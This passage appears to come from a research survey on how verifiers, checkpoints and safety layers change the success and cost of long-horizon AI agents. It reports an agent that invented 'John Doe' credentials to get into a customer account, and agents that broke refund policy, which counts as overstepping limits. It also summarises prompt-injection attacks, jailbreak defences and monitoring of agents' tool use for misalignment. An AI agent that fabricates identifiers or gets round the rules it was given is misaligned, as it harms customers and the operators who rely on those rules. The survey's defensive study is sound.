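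They then added a perfect check written as a program and counted each use of it as 1, 4 or 16 steps. Of the intervals they tried, checking every 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively gave the lowest total, as the formula had predicted. For a check that counted as one step, they predicted a total of 24.4 steps at the best interval and measured 24.2. The formula gives a total of about 38 steps with only a single check at the end.

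In a final comparison, they looked for the lowest-cost method that would fail on no more than 10% of chains. Their rule gave a check every four steps. This method failed on one chain in 100 and had a cost of 25.2, exactly as predicted, which was the lowest of any method that met the target.

This is good evidence for the formula where its assumptions hold. The test's design met several of them: a program could verify a stretch of arithmetic perfectly, going back required only repeating the work, and no action had effects outside the chain. The test measured the resources needed for reliable work at only one task length, so it did not compare short tasks with long ones.

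A further experiment shows that a step is not a fixed unit. On chains of 16 mathematics problems, GPT-6 Astra solved 65 of 70 chains when it worked through each chain in a single call. When it worked one problem at a time with a verifier, it solved all 70 but used about two and a half times as many input tokens. For a model that can handle 16 problems in one call, a "16-step task" may be closer to a single step with a 7% chance of failure.

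### Where the assumptions fail

Errors are not independent. Zhao and colleagues found that error rates varied sharply from one point in a chain to another, even in their arithmetic test. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of repeated tool-using runs in which one departure from the usual sequence of calls made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart too. Like self-conditioning, this dependence makes early detection more valuable.

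Dependence across attempts is worse for checkpoints. Zhao and colleagues prove that their formula still gives upper and lower limits on cost if the chance of an error at each step stays within known bounds, including after every rollback. But an agent that misunderstands an instruction may make the same mistake each time it returns to the checkpoint. If 2% of ten-step stretches contained a mistake that the agent always repeated, 18% of 100-step tasks would never finish, however large the budget.

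Retries after a rejection have the same weakness. In the customer-service experiments, Sah and colleagues found that agents either recovered on the first attempt or got stuck. Runs in which the verifier rejected an action and the environment also returned an error succeeded only 7.7% of the time, and the two problems together reduced success by more than the sum of their separate effects. Longer runs give both problems more chances to occur, so the share of false alarms that cause a run to fail may rise with length.

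The models above also treat any uncaught slip as fatal, although agents sometimes notice their own mistakes. Wang and colleagues model a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or failed, and a contaminated run can become clean again. In this model, long-run survival depends mostly on how often the agent recovers. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) concludes that agents generally cannot see their own first error, which suggests that recovery without an outside check is rare.

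Perfect checks are rare too. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, found that model-based checks rejected more correct work when they reviewed more steps at once. People also miss errors. In a preliminary study by Zhou and colleagues, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. If a check passes a bad state, the harness saves it as a checkpoint, and every later rollback returns to the error. Keeping several old checkpoints helps, but Aupy and colleagues point out that an error may be detected only after the last good checkpoint is gone, and the job must then restart from the beginning.

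Rollback is often incomplete. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes coding agents that undo their file edits with the version-control program Git. This leaves running programs as they were, so the files and the programs no longer match. The agent then resumes from a state that never existed during the original run, which violates the formula's assumption that it can repeat the stretch.

Some actions cannot be undone. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, warns that an agent that returns to a checkpoint may send a payment twice, because it writes a slightly different request and the payment system treats it as new. The harness can prevent this by recording the result of each irreversible action and reusing it after a rollback. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey provided any rollback mechanism.

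If even a small share of mistakes are irreversible, success again declines exponentially with task length. Suppose one mistake in ten permanently ruins the task. An agent that gets 99% of steps right, with a perfect check every ten steps and an unlimited budget, would then complete about 90% of 100-step tasks but only 35% of 1,000-step tasks. More frequent checkpoints would barely help, because the damage is done before the check runs. Irreversible actions have to be checked before the agent takes them. A false alarm can then make the run fail, and the one-step condition applies again.

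## Experiments that add safety layers to agents

A check's effect on an agent's success rate depends on how many errors it fixes and how many correct steps it ruins. Experiments have measured some of these effects, mostly on single requests and short tasks. The safety layers they tested reduced agents' successes by between almost nothing and about two-fifths, depending on the layer's design.

### Screening single requests

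Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping people make weapons of mass destruction. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a list of permitted and forbidden topics, had a language model generate examples of each, and trained two classifiers on those examples. One checks the user's message, and the other scores the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway through.

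Sharma and colleagues tested the system on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The classifiers reduced the share of jailbreaks that succeeded from 86% to less than 5%. On 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and computing costs rose by 23.7%. The refusal rate depended partly on the classifiers' thresholds, which the researchers set to catch as many jailbreaks as possible while keeping false alarms below fixed limits.

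*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computing needed for screening by splitting it into two stages. A probe, which is a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, checks all traffic with almost no extra computing. It sends about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier, and the harness combines the two scores to decide whether to refuse. This system needed 3.5% as much computing as the older one. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the overhead at roughly 1% of the computing needed to run the model. Human testers also found fewer serious vulnerabilities, about 0.005 per thousand attempts compared with 0.019 for the older system.

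In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, the newer design also refused about a third fewer harmless queries than the older one, with the rate falling from 0.073% of production queries to 0.05%. Anthropic reports a fall of 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but those two figures come from different years and settings.

Open guard models can reduce a chat model's usefulness more. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), four defences that developers can add lowered it by between 0.8% and 9.6%. Monitoring an agent's tool use may also take more computing power than screening chat. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for language models, OpenAI monitors all tool use by its Astra model for signs of misalignment and describes the computing power required as significant.

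These experiments did not involve long tasks, but they suggest how the drawbacks of safety layers might change with task length. A classifier that reads everything once adds about the same percentage to the computing bill of a short task and a long one, but the chance of at least one wrongful refusal can rise with the number of requests. If each request had an independent 0.05% chance of being wrongly refused, that chance would be 5% for a task of 100 requests and 22% for a task of 500.

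Refusals probably cluster by subject. Sharma and colleagues saw a larger increase in false alarms on questions about chemistry. The classifier might therefore repeatedly block an agent working for a chemist but never block one working for an accountant.

### Defences against planted instructions

Attackers can plant instructions in the emails, web pages and files that a tool-using agent reads, an attack called prompt injection. AgentDojo is a benchmark that tests defences against prompt injection on short tool-use tasks. It also measures how often the agent completes its tasks when there is no attack, so a drop in that rate shows how much a defence reduces the agent's capability.

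Safety layers can make an agent fail many more tasks, even short ones. *The Price of Safety* (2026) cites a detector whose false alarms cut GPT-4o's success rate on tasks without attacks from 69.0% to 41.5%, a loss of about two in five of the tasks it would otherwise have completed.

CaMeL avoids relying on a detector. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains, it divides the work between two language models:

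1. One model reads only the user's request, which CaMeL trusts, and writes a plan for the task.
2. The other model reads untrusted material, such as the text of an email, but cannot use any tools.
3. An ordinary program carries out the plan. It records where each piece of data came from and checks a set of rules before every tool call.

If an email contains an instruction to send a file to a stranger, the planning model never reads it. If the email supplies a false address instead, the program can detect that the address came from an untrusted source and block anything sent there.

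*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with "comparable task performance". *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss of capability as "comparatively modest" and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. CaMeL could still reduce performance more on tasks with many dependent steps, because its planner must choose each step without reading untrusted data. That is difficult when the right next step depends on the contents of an email or web page.

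Defences also use extra tokens. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) tested Tool-Guard, which protects agents against malicious instructions hidden in the descriptions of their tools. On AgentDojo tasks without attacks, an agent with Tool-Guard used 1.45 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. Several competing defences used roughly three times as many as the undefended agent.

Many studies of defences do not measure their overhead. *The Price of Safety* notes that most papers on protecting an agent's memory report only how often attacks succeed. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) compares the reported overhead of six systems that monitor agents or enforce rules while the agents work. Only one system's overhead was reported in units of time, at a few milliseconds per rule.

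### The Verifier Tax experiment

Sah and colleagues measured success, rule-breaking and token use together. They used τ-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. A run succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. They tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. Each model attempted every task three times in each of three designs, for 2,970 runs in all.

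In the simplest design, the harness carried out whatever the model proposed. The other two designs called the same model three times per turn. A planning call suggested the next step, an acting call wrote a message or tool call, and a verifying call approved or rejected it. After a rejection, the acting call received the reason and tried again. After three rejections in one turn, the harness let the last proposal through so the run could continue.

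The two designs with verifiers differed only in the verifier's instructions. The general verifier looked for obvious mistakes, while the policy verifier also had the company's rules.

In one airline run, a customer claimed to have booked a cheap ticket ten hours earlier and demanded a full refund. The booking record showed that more than 24 hours had passed, which ruled out a refund. The agent started to issue one anyway, but the policy verifier rejected the action. The agent then explained the rule and passed the customer to a human colleague, which was the correct outcome, so the check prevented both a policy violation and a failed task.

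Across all runs, though, the verifiers had little effect on success. The table shows the overall success rate and, in brackets, the rate of success without breaking a rule.

| Model and tasks | No verifier | General verifier | Policy verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% (0.0%) | 25.3% (0.7%) | 23.3% (0.0%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% (0.0%) | 20.0% (0.0%) | 21.5% (0.6%) |
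| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% (0.7%) | 26.0% (5.3%) | 25.3% (4.7%) |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% (2.6%) | 5.5% (4.4%) | 5.5% (2.9%) |

The largest change in overall success was a 3.4-point drop. Each airline figure comes from 150 runs, and each retail figure from 345. If the runs were independent, chance could produce differences of nearly 10 points on the airline tasks. The experiment does not show that verifiers reduced success, but it could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

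The clearest change was in GLM-4-9B's airline runs, where safe successes rose from one in 150 without a verifier to eight with the general verifier and seven with the policy verifier. This suggests a benefit, though the numbers are small. Neither verifier lowered the safe success rate (SSR) in any of the four settings, although Dantas and colleagues summarise the finding as "Enforcement reduces SSR". They rate the certainty of the evidence as "Very Low", partly because nobody has replicated the experiment.

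The measurable overhead was in tokens. With the policy verifier, GPT-OSS-20B's average use on airline tasks rose from 32,500 to 90,100 per run, the largest of the 2.0- to 2.8-fold increases mentioned earlier. These totals include the planning calls, and the experiment cannot separate the planner's effect from the verifier's because no design had a planner without a verifier. The agent without a verifier could have attempted each task at least twice with the same number of tokens, but Sah and colleagues did not test this.

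The token counts also suggest that overhead grows in longer runs. The median run with the policy verifier used 1.8 to 2.6 times as many tokens as the median run without one. At the 95th percentile, the ratio was 2.6 to 3.2, probably because each extra call has to process the conversation so far. This comparison is only indirect evidence about task length, because agents also have longer runs when they struggle.

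### Did blocking stop agents from succeeding?

Sah and colleagues concluded that verifiers spotted violations well but agents struggled to find a permitted way to continue. On the retail tasks, GPT-OSS-20B's verifier rejected 94% of forbidden proposals, yet nearly all the model's successful runs broke a rule. The harness lets a proposal through after three rejections, but only 28 of the 1,980 runs with a verifier reached that point, too few to explain the broken rules.

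The verifier's instructions are a more likely explanation. They required it to approve any tool that searched for a customer, because the agent needs such a search to identify the customer. In one retail run without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The search worked, and the agent got into an account and completed the task.

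A verifier that followed its instructions would have approved that search. Made-up details of this kind accounted for more than 93% of GPT-OSS-20B's violations on retail tasks. So the low rate of safe success may reflect a gap in the rules more than the agent's response to being blocked. Sah and colleagues propose closing the gap with a program that rejects any identifier that did not come from an earlier tool result.

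They also point to low success after a block. With the policy verifier, GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in 20.9% of airline runs after an intervention. But its success rate across all airline runs with that verifier was only 23.3%. The other settings show the same pattern:

| Model and tasks, with policy verifier | Success after an intervention | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 20.9% | 23.3% |
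| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 17.4% | 21.5% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 23.9% | 25.3% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 6.1% | 5.5% |

The agents therefore did about as badly after a block as they did overall, which suggests they were too weak for most of the tasks. Sah and colleagues also report a recovery rate near zero after safety rejections on retail tasks, but for GPT-OSS-20B this figure is based on three cases.

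Another comparison gives a similar result. Runs with neither a rejection nor an error from the environment succeeded 21.3% of the time, compared with 18.7% for runs with only a rejection. Even that small gap may exist because rejections were more common on harder tasks. To measure the effect of blocking itself, an experiment could have the harness ignore a random half of the rejections in a simulated environment and compare the results.

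After a rejection, the agent's next proposal passed the verifier in more than 95% of 2,414 cases. This is a high recovery rate in the sense that matters for the mathematical model, but an approved proposal might not have moved the task forward.

A layer can also help the agent recover by guiding it to a permitted action. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, which translates rules about the order of actions into formal logic. While the model writes a tool call, the system blocks any token that would break a rule, so the model produces a permitted call instead. In tests on retail and airline tasks, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task success rose from 66.1% to 70.6%.

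That is a negative tax on tasks similar to those Sah and colleagues used, but the model was much stronger, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from Agent-C's method. The method's overhead is also unknown.

### Turn limits and task length

*The Verifier Tax* calls its results "horizon dependent" in its full title, but the horizon in this experiment is the number of turns an agent may take. The next table shows how many runs had succeeded by a given turn. Each cell gives the number for the design without a verifier, then the number for the design with the policy verifier.

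| Model and tasks | By turn 5 | By turn 15 | By turn 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 16.0%, 9.3% | 22.7%, 22.0% | 22.7%, 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 4.1%, 6.7% | 21.2%, 21.2% | 21.2%, 21.2% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 2.7%, 3.3% | 22.0%, 20.7% | 28.7%, 25.3% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 1.2%, 0.0% | 4.6%, 4.3% | 4.9%, 5.5% |

In the first row, the verifier seems to delay success. The agent with the verifier was 6.7 points behind the agent without it at turn 5 but had almost caught up by turn 15. If this effect is real, a verifier would reduce the success rate more under a tight turn limit. Rejected proposals did not use up turns, so the delay would have to come from extra exchanges with the customer, such as a request for identification. However, the gap at turn 5 is ten runs out of 150, and the pattern is reversed for the same model on the retail tasks.

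The data also contain inconsistencies. GPT-OSS-20B had a limit of 15 turns, but the figures include a few successes after turn 15. For GLM-4-9B on airline tasks without a verifier, another table in the paper gives 17.3% success by turn 15, not 22.0%.

Sah and colleagues then varied the turn limit from 10 to 80, using GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks. The success rate was 3.2% with a limit of 15 turns and 5.2% with 30, and higher limits brought no further improvement. They concluded that the agent failed because it lacked the ability to do the tasks, not because it ran out of turns.

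That may be correct, but the same model succeeded on about 21% of retail tasks with a 15-turn limit in the main experiment. Sah and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of results because the simulated customer behaved randomly. Random variation is very unlikely to account for the difference between 21% and 3%, so some other part of the set-up probably differed.

Raising the turn limit does not make a task longer, so the sweep over turn limits cannot show whether a verifier helps more on a task with five dependent steps or one with fifty.

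### DreamGuard and early warnings

Some dangers appear only over several steps. An agent might find an internal file, move it to a shared folder and later create a public link to the folder. Each action looks routine, but together they leak the file. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) designed a monitor to detect risk that builds up gradually like this.

DreamGuard keeps a fixed-size numerical summary of everything the agent has done. Before each action, a small neural network predicts how the action would change that summary. It then estimates the immediate danger and the risk that the run is heading towards harm. DreamGuard stops the action if the immediate danger or the combined risk is too high.

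Lin and colleagues tested it live with GPT-5.1 on 48 unsafe cases and 52 harmless ones, with simulated tools and a maximum of six steps. They ran the same test with six other guardrails and with none:

| Guardrail | Safety rate on unsafe cases | Success on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 94.2% |
| AgentDoG-1.5 | 31.3% | 90.4% |
| SafePred | 41.7% | 67.3% |
| GuardAgent | 50.0% | 76.9% |
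| PolicyGuard | 50.0% | 80.8% |
| TRACES | 56.3% | 90.4% |
| TS-Guard | 66.7% | 90.4% |
| DreamGuard | 72.9% | 90.4% |

With DreamGuard, the agent completed two fewer of the 52 harmless tasks, a drop of 3.8 points that could be chance. SafePred caused a 27-point drop and provided less protection. The agent and the short tasks were the same, so the choice of guardrail made a large difference to how much capability was lost, and stronger protection did not require a larger loss.

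For the long-horizon results, Lin and colleagues instead ran the guardrails on recordings from SafetyDrift, a collection of runs in which risk builds up over several steps. DreamGuard flagged 96.3% of the unsafe runs and 3.7% of the safe ones. Its early warnings came an average of 3.6 steps before the first harmful action.

The test used completed runs, so it shows whether DreamGuard can detect danger but not whether the agent could still have finished its work after the warning. An early warning gives people more time to prevent harm, but it may also stop an agent that would have corrected itself. Lin and colleagues list as a limitation that DreamGuard does not suggest a safer action.

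The low false-alarm rate on SafetyDrift does not show that DreamGuard works better on long runs, because Lin and colleagues trained it and set its thresholds on other runs from that collection. With the same thresholds, it flagged 29.4% of safe runs on AgentDojo. The SafetyDrift sample also seems small. All the reported false-alarm rates are multiples of 1/27, which suggests that 3.7% represents one flagged run out of 27 safe ones.

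Lin and colleagues set the threshold for accumulated risk using the highest score from each safe run, which controls the chance of a false alarm over the whole run instead of at each step. This should keep false alarms from building up in runs about as long as those used to set the threshold, but longer runs would give the score more chances to cross it.

DreamGuard was also faster, taking about 25 milliseconds per check, while GuardAgent, which uses a language model to reason about each action, took about six seconds. Over 500 steps, DreamGuard would add 13 seconds and GuardAgent 52 minutes. DreamGuard also does not have to reread a growing history at every step, because its summary has a fixed size.

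### When the harness changes the question

An experiment can mistake a change in measurement for a change in safety. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, investigated this with six leading models and 60,112 scored answers. The study compared direct questions with three kinds of harness. None of them was a safety layer:

- ReAct has the model alternate between written reasoning and actions.
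- The multi-agent harness uses several model calls that work together.
- Map-reduce splits a question into parts, sends the parts to separate model calls and combines their answers.

ReAct and the multi-agent harness each lowered average safety scores by 0.8 points. Map-reduce lowered them by 7.3 points, largely because it often dropped the answer options when it split up a multiple-choice question. The model then answered the pieces as open-ended questions, and a final call had to turn those answers into a choice.

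Changing the question format affected safety scores more than most of the harnesses did. When Gringras asked the same questions in multiple-choice and open form, the scores differed by about 5 to 20 points. The two formats required different scoring methods, so these gaps do not mean that the model itself became more or less safe.

The effects differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. On questions that tested whether a model flatters the user or gives an honest answer, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The scoring method also mattered, since four of five findings would have changed if Gringras had identified refusals by searching for keywords instead of using a model as a judge.

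Experiments with safety layers have the same problem, because adding a verifier may also change the agent's instructions, add text to its context or require a particular format for tool calls. In the experiment by Sah and colleagues, the designs with verifiers also gave the agent a written plan. Researchers could isolate the effect of the check by running the same harness with a verifier that approves everything.

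### The effect of task length is still unmeasured

None of these experiments applied the same safety layer to tasks of different lengths. Comparing results from separate benchmarks is a poor substitute, because the tasks, models and rules differ too. DreamGuard's false-alarm rates on SafetyDrift and AgentDojo show how misleading such a comparison could be.

Dantas and colleagues suggest one reason why blocking might do more harm on long tasks. A model rarely sees rejected actions during training, so a rejection puts it in an unfamiliar situation where it is more likely to make mistakes. Each mistake could lead to another unfamiliar situation. Research on imitation learning has shown that the number of mistakes can then grow with the square of the number of steps, so a task ten times as long could involve up to a hundred times as many mistakes.

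They present this as a hypothesis, and no study in their survey tests it. In *The Verifier Tax*, runs with and without rejections had similar success rates, which gives the hypothesis little support, but those runs lasted at most 30 turns. Existing systems for formally verifying an agent's plans also handle only about 5 to 30 actions, according to Dantas and colleagues.

A direct test would use one kind of task and vary the number of dependent steps, for example from 5 to 500. At each length, the same agent would run with and without the same safety layer, on an equal token budget. The experiment would need to record false alarms, wrong approvals and recovery as well as success.

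## Verifier-guided search: checking steps and choosing among attempts

A verifier that can only reject an action leaves the agent to find another. In verifier-guided search, the harness first collects several options and the verifier picks one. A poor judgment can then discard a good option, but it doesn't leave the agent stuck.

The harness can offer this choice at each step. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026) describes the procedure for agents that act in a physical or simulated space. The agent proposes several actions, and a verifier rates each one yes or no several times. The harness averages the ratings for each action, carries out the one with the highest average, and repeats this at the next step. Alternatively, the agent can attempt the whole task several times in separate copies of the environment, and the verifier picks one of the finished results.

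Task length affects these methods very differently. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right, its errors are independent, and the verifier always finds a correct option if there is one. Both methods in the table generate twice as many actions as a single attempt.

| Steps | One attempt | Better of two finished attempts | Better of two actions at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
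| 100 | 36.6% | 59.8% | 99.0% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 1.3% | 95.1% |

A finished attempt succeeds only if every step is right, so a second attempt at a 500-step task is very likely to fail too. If the agent instead proposes two actions at each step, both are wrong only once in 10,000 steps. Real agents and verifiers fall well short of these assumptions, but one experiment came close to meeting them.

### A million steps without an error

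Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks, the shortest solution takes 2^*D* − 1 moves, or 31 moves for five disks and 1,048,575 for twenty. In earlier tests, leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

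In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that a system called MAKER had solved the twenty-disk puzzle without a wrong move. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering.

MAKER gives each model call just one move to make. The call receives only the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and it returns the next move and the resulting position. Leaving out the rest of the history prevents earlier text from confusing the model.

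The harness makes several such calls for each move and counts identical answers as votes. It accepts an answer once that answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. It also discards any response that is too long or in the wrong format, without trying to repair it, because these are signs that the model has become confused.

Let *p* be the chance that a vote is right, and assume the worst case, in which all the wrong votes agree with each other. For every sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by *k*, there is a mirror image in which the wrong answer wins by *k*. The mirror image is less likely by a factor of ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*. The chance of accepting the right answer is therefore

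step success = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

A task of *s* steps succeeds with this probability raised to the power *s*. If the model gets 99% of votes right, requiring one more vote of lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely. A lead of two votes is enough to complete 100 steps about 99% of the time. Keeping that success rate takes a lead of three for 10,000 steps and four for a million.

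In general, to finish the task with probability *t*, the harness needs a lead of

*k* = ln(*t*^(−1/*s*) − 1) / ln((1 − *p*)/*p*),

rounded up. This grows in proportion to ln *s*. The expected number of calls is about *sk*/(2*p* − 1), so the total cost grows as *s* ln *s*, only slightly faster than the task itself. In the million-step example, it comes to about 4.1 million calls.

The cost rises much faster if each call handles several steps. With *m* steps per call, and *c* as the cost of generating one step, the total is about

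*csk* / (*p*^(*m*−1) × (2*p* − 1)).

The cost grows exponentially with *m*, the number of steps per call, because longer answers are less likely to be right throughout and the harness therefore needs more samples to find enough that match. At 99% accuracy per step, dividing by *p*^(*m*−1) multiplies the cost by 2.7 with 100 steps per call and by about 23,000 with 1,000. Long gaps between checkpoints raise the cost for the same reason.

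Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated each model's error rate from a sample of moves. The rates barely changed with more disks, and the formula put the required lead at three votes for GPT-4.1 mini. In the full run, the first three votes settled the great majority of moves, though one move took 18 rounds of voting.

Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding long and badly formatted answers helped mainly with errors that several calls shared, reducing the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

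This is the clearest evidence so far that scaffolding can help more on longer tasks. Models hardly needed it with five disks, but with twenty, MAKER completed a solution far longer than any a single model had managed. The comparison does not isolate the effect of voting, however, because MAKER also split up the work and kept track of the disks, while the earlier models had to write out the whole solution themselves.

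The task was also unusually well suited to the method. The prompt supplied the strategy, so the model only had to apply it. The harness could compare answers exactly, which is harder with code because two different edits to a program may both be correct. A short program can solve the whole puzzle, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge, so a coding agent could finish it in one turn. They used the puzzle to test whether models can carry out a known plan.

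Voting also fails if a wrong answer is more common than the right one. Suppose the model gets a particular step right 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%. With a lead of three, the harness would accept the right answer only 23% of the time, so one such step would probably make the whole run fail. A larger lead would make the harness even less likely to accept the right answer.

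### Why retrying has a ceiling

When the harness cannot compare answers exactly, it can have the agent keep trying until a verifier accepts the result. More attempts cannot remove the verifier's wrong approvals, a limit that Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) described in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*.

For example, suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem, and the verifier accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 30 correct ones and 7 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is correct about 81% of the time (30/37). Retrying after a rejection doesn't raise this percentage, because each new answer has the same 30% chance of being correct.

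| Attempts allowed | Accepts a correct answer | Accepts a wrong answer | Accepts nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 7% | 63% |
| 5 | 73% | 17% | 10% |
| Unlimited | 81% | 19% | 0% |

A stronger model that gets 85% right on its first attempt would remain more accurate than the weaker one, however many times the weaker one retried. The ceiling on the weaker model's accuracy follows from the formula that Zhao and colleagues derived for retrying a single step, applied here to a whole task.

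Retrying can be worse when some problems are too hard for the model. If the model can never solve a problem, any answer the verifier accepts is wrong. With the same 10% rate of wrong approvals, the verifier would accept a wrong answer within ten attempts 65% of the time.

Stroebl and colleagues tested this on two sets of short programming problems. They used the ordinary tests as the verifier and a larger, hidden set of tests to decide which programs were correct. Weaker models more often produced wrong programs that passed the ordinary tests. Several could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, no matter how many times they retried. When the researchers counted an accepted wrong program as a loss, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for some models it was zero.

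If the agent retries each step, the ceiling on its success rate falls as the task gets longer. In the earlier example with a 1% slip rate and 20% wrong approvals, an agent with unlimited retries completes 82% of 100-step tasks but only 36% of 500-step tasks. Without a check, it would complete just 0.7% of the 500-step tasks.

The models in these experiments are old, but the arithmetic still applies. A verifier that makes fewer wrong approvals raises the ceiling. Verifiers from 2026 are designed to reduce these errors by comparing options side by side or running their own tests.

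### Choosing among actions

When a language model scores two pieces of work from 1 to 20, it often gives both the same score. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids these ties by averaging all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model splits its probability between 14 and 15, the result is a number in between.

They tested the method on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, and on Terminal-Bench, in which agents carry out tasks on a computer's command line. As the number of proposed actions per step rose from one to nine, success rose as follows:

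| Benchmark | One action | Three actions | Nine actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 48.7% | 54.0% | 55.7% |
| Terminal-Bench | 49.8% | 51.4% | 54.3% |

These gains of 7.0 and 4.5 points are substantial, but so is the overhead. With nine options, the agent generates nine proposals at every step, and the verifier then compares them.

The quality of the verifier can matter more than the number of options. *Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model, TMAX-9B, on a smaller version of Terminal-Bench. Without a verifier, the model succeeded in 50.0% of runs. When GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, chose among eight actions at each step, success rose to 68.0%. When TMAX-9B itself chose among eight actions in a single comparison, success was 51.0%.

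So the small model could often propose a better action but not recognise it. However, the 18-point gain comes partly from the stronger model's ability, and a developer who can afford GPT-5.6 Sol as a verifier might prefer to use it as the agent.

TMAX-9B did better when it compared the actions two at a time, reaching a success rate of 54.8%. This took 28 comparisons for each set of eight actions, and the verifier's output rose from about 600 tokens per run to 126,000. Training a copy of TMAX-9B on GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons raised success further, to 57.1%.

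Checking only some steps can reduce these costs. Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) studied this in *SWE-Verifier*, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from real software projects. In preliminary tests, the model MiniMax-M2.7 proposed five actions at selected steps and chose among them itself. Zou and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, SWE-Verifier, to score the agent's first proposal. The harness requests alternatives only if the score is low.

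| Method, with MiniMax-M2.7 as the agent | Steps checked | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| Every step | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |
| Closing steps only | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |
| SWE-Verifier | 3.4% | 77.2% | 1.09 |
| Choosing among three finished attempts | – | 75.9% | 3.50 |

The preliminary results, in the second to fourth rows, each come from a single run. The baseline averages three runs, which varied by about 1.4 points, so the apparent advantage of checking the closing steps could be chance. The evidence for SWE-Verifier is stronger. Its result also averages three runs, and success rose by a similar amount, from 72.6% to 74.3%, when Zou and colleagues used the verifier with a different agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They tuned the threshold for MiniMax-M2.7 on some of the benchmark's own tasks but did not retune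 it for DeepSeek.

A gain of 1.7 points is about nine more tasks out of 500. The cost figures leave out the small verifier's compute, so the true overhead is somewhat higher than 9%. Even so, the verifier had a small negative tax and was a better use of money than making three full attempts and choosing among them.

Checking more steps could even lower the success rate. On 202 tasks whose outcomes varied a lot between runs, one version of SWE-Verifier raised success from 68.5% to 72.3% when it checked about 0.5% of steps. When it checked every step, success was only 67.2%. The unchecked runs varied by about 3.5 points, so the 1.3-point drop below the baseline may be noise, but the extra checks clearly brought no benefit. Zou and colleagues suggest that the verifier had learned to compare very different actions and was less able to distinguish between similar proposals from the same agent.

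The prompt a harness uses to get alternatives also matters. When the researchers told MiniMax-M2.7 that a verifier would choose among its proposals and that it should make them diverse, its success rate fell to about 70%. The agent started fixing the bug at a different point in its work, which suggests the instruction disrupted its usual way of solving problems.

### Choosing among finished attempts

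A verifier has more evidence when it judges a finished attempt than when it judges a proposed action, because the results of the attempt are available. Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 make five attempts at each task in the second version of Terminal-Bench. A single attempt succeeded 83.1% of the time on average, and the attempt chosen by their verifier succeeded 86.5% of the time. Choosing a successful attempt whenever there was one would have raised the rate to 92.1%.

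On SWE-bench Verified, the verifier chose among three attempts, each from a different model. Its choices solved 78.2% of tasks, compared with an average of 76.1% for the three models and 76.8% for the best one. Perfect choices would have solved 84.4%. In both experiments, the verifier captured well under half of the possible improvement, at several times the cost of a single attempt.

These verifiers read a record of each attempt. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the verifier access to the task's files and tools so that it can check the claims itself. In the paper's example, a user asks for a company's annual revenue. Two attempts take 100 million from a draft report, and a third takes 120 million from the final version. All three give the currency as dollars, when it should be euros. A majority vote would choose the wrong amount, and choosing any of the three would leave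 the currency wrong.

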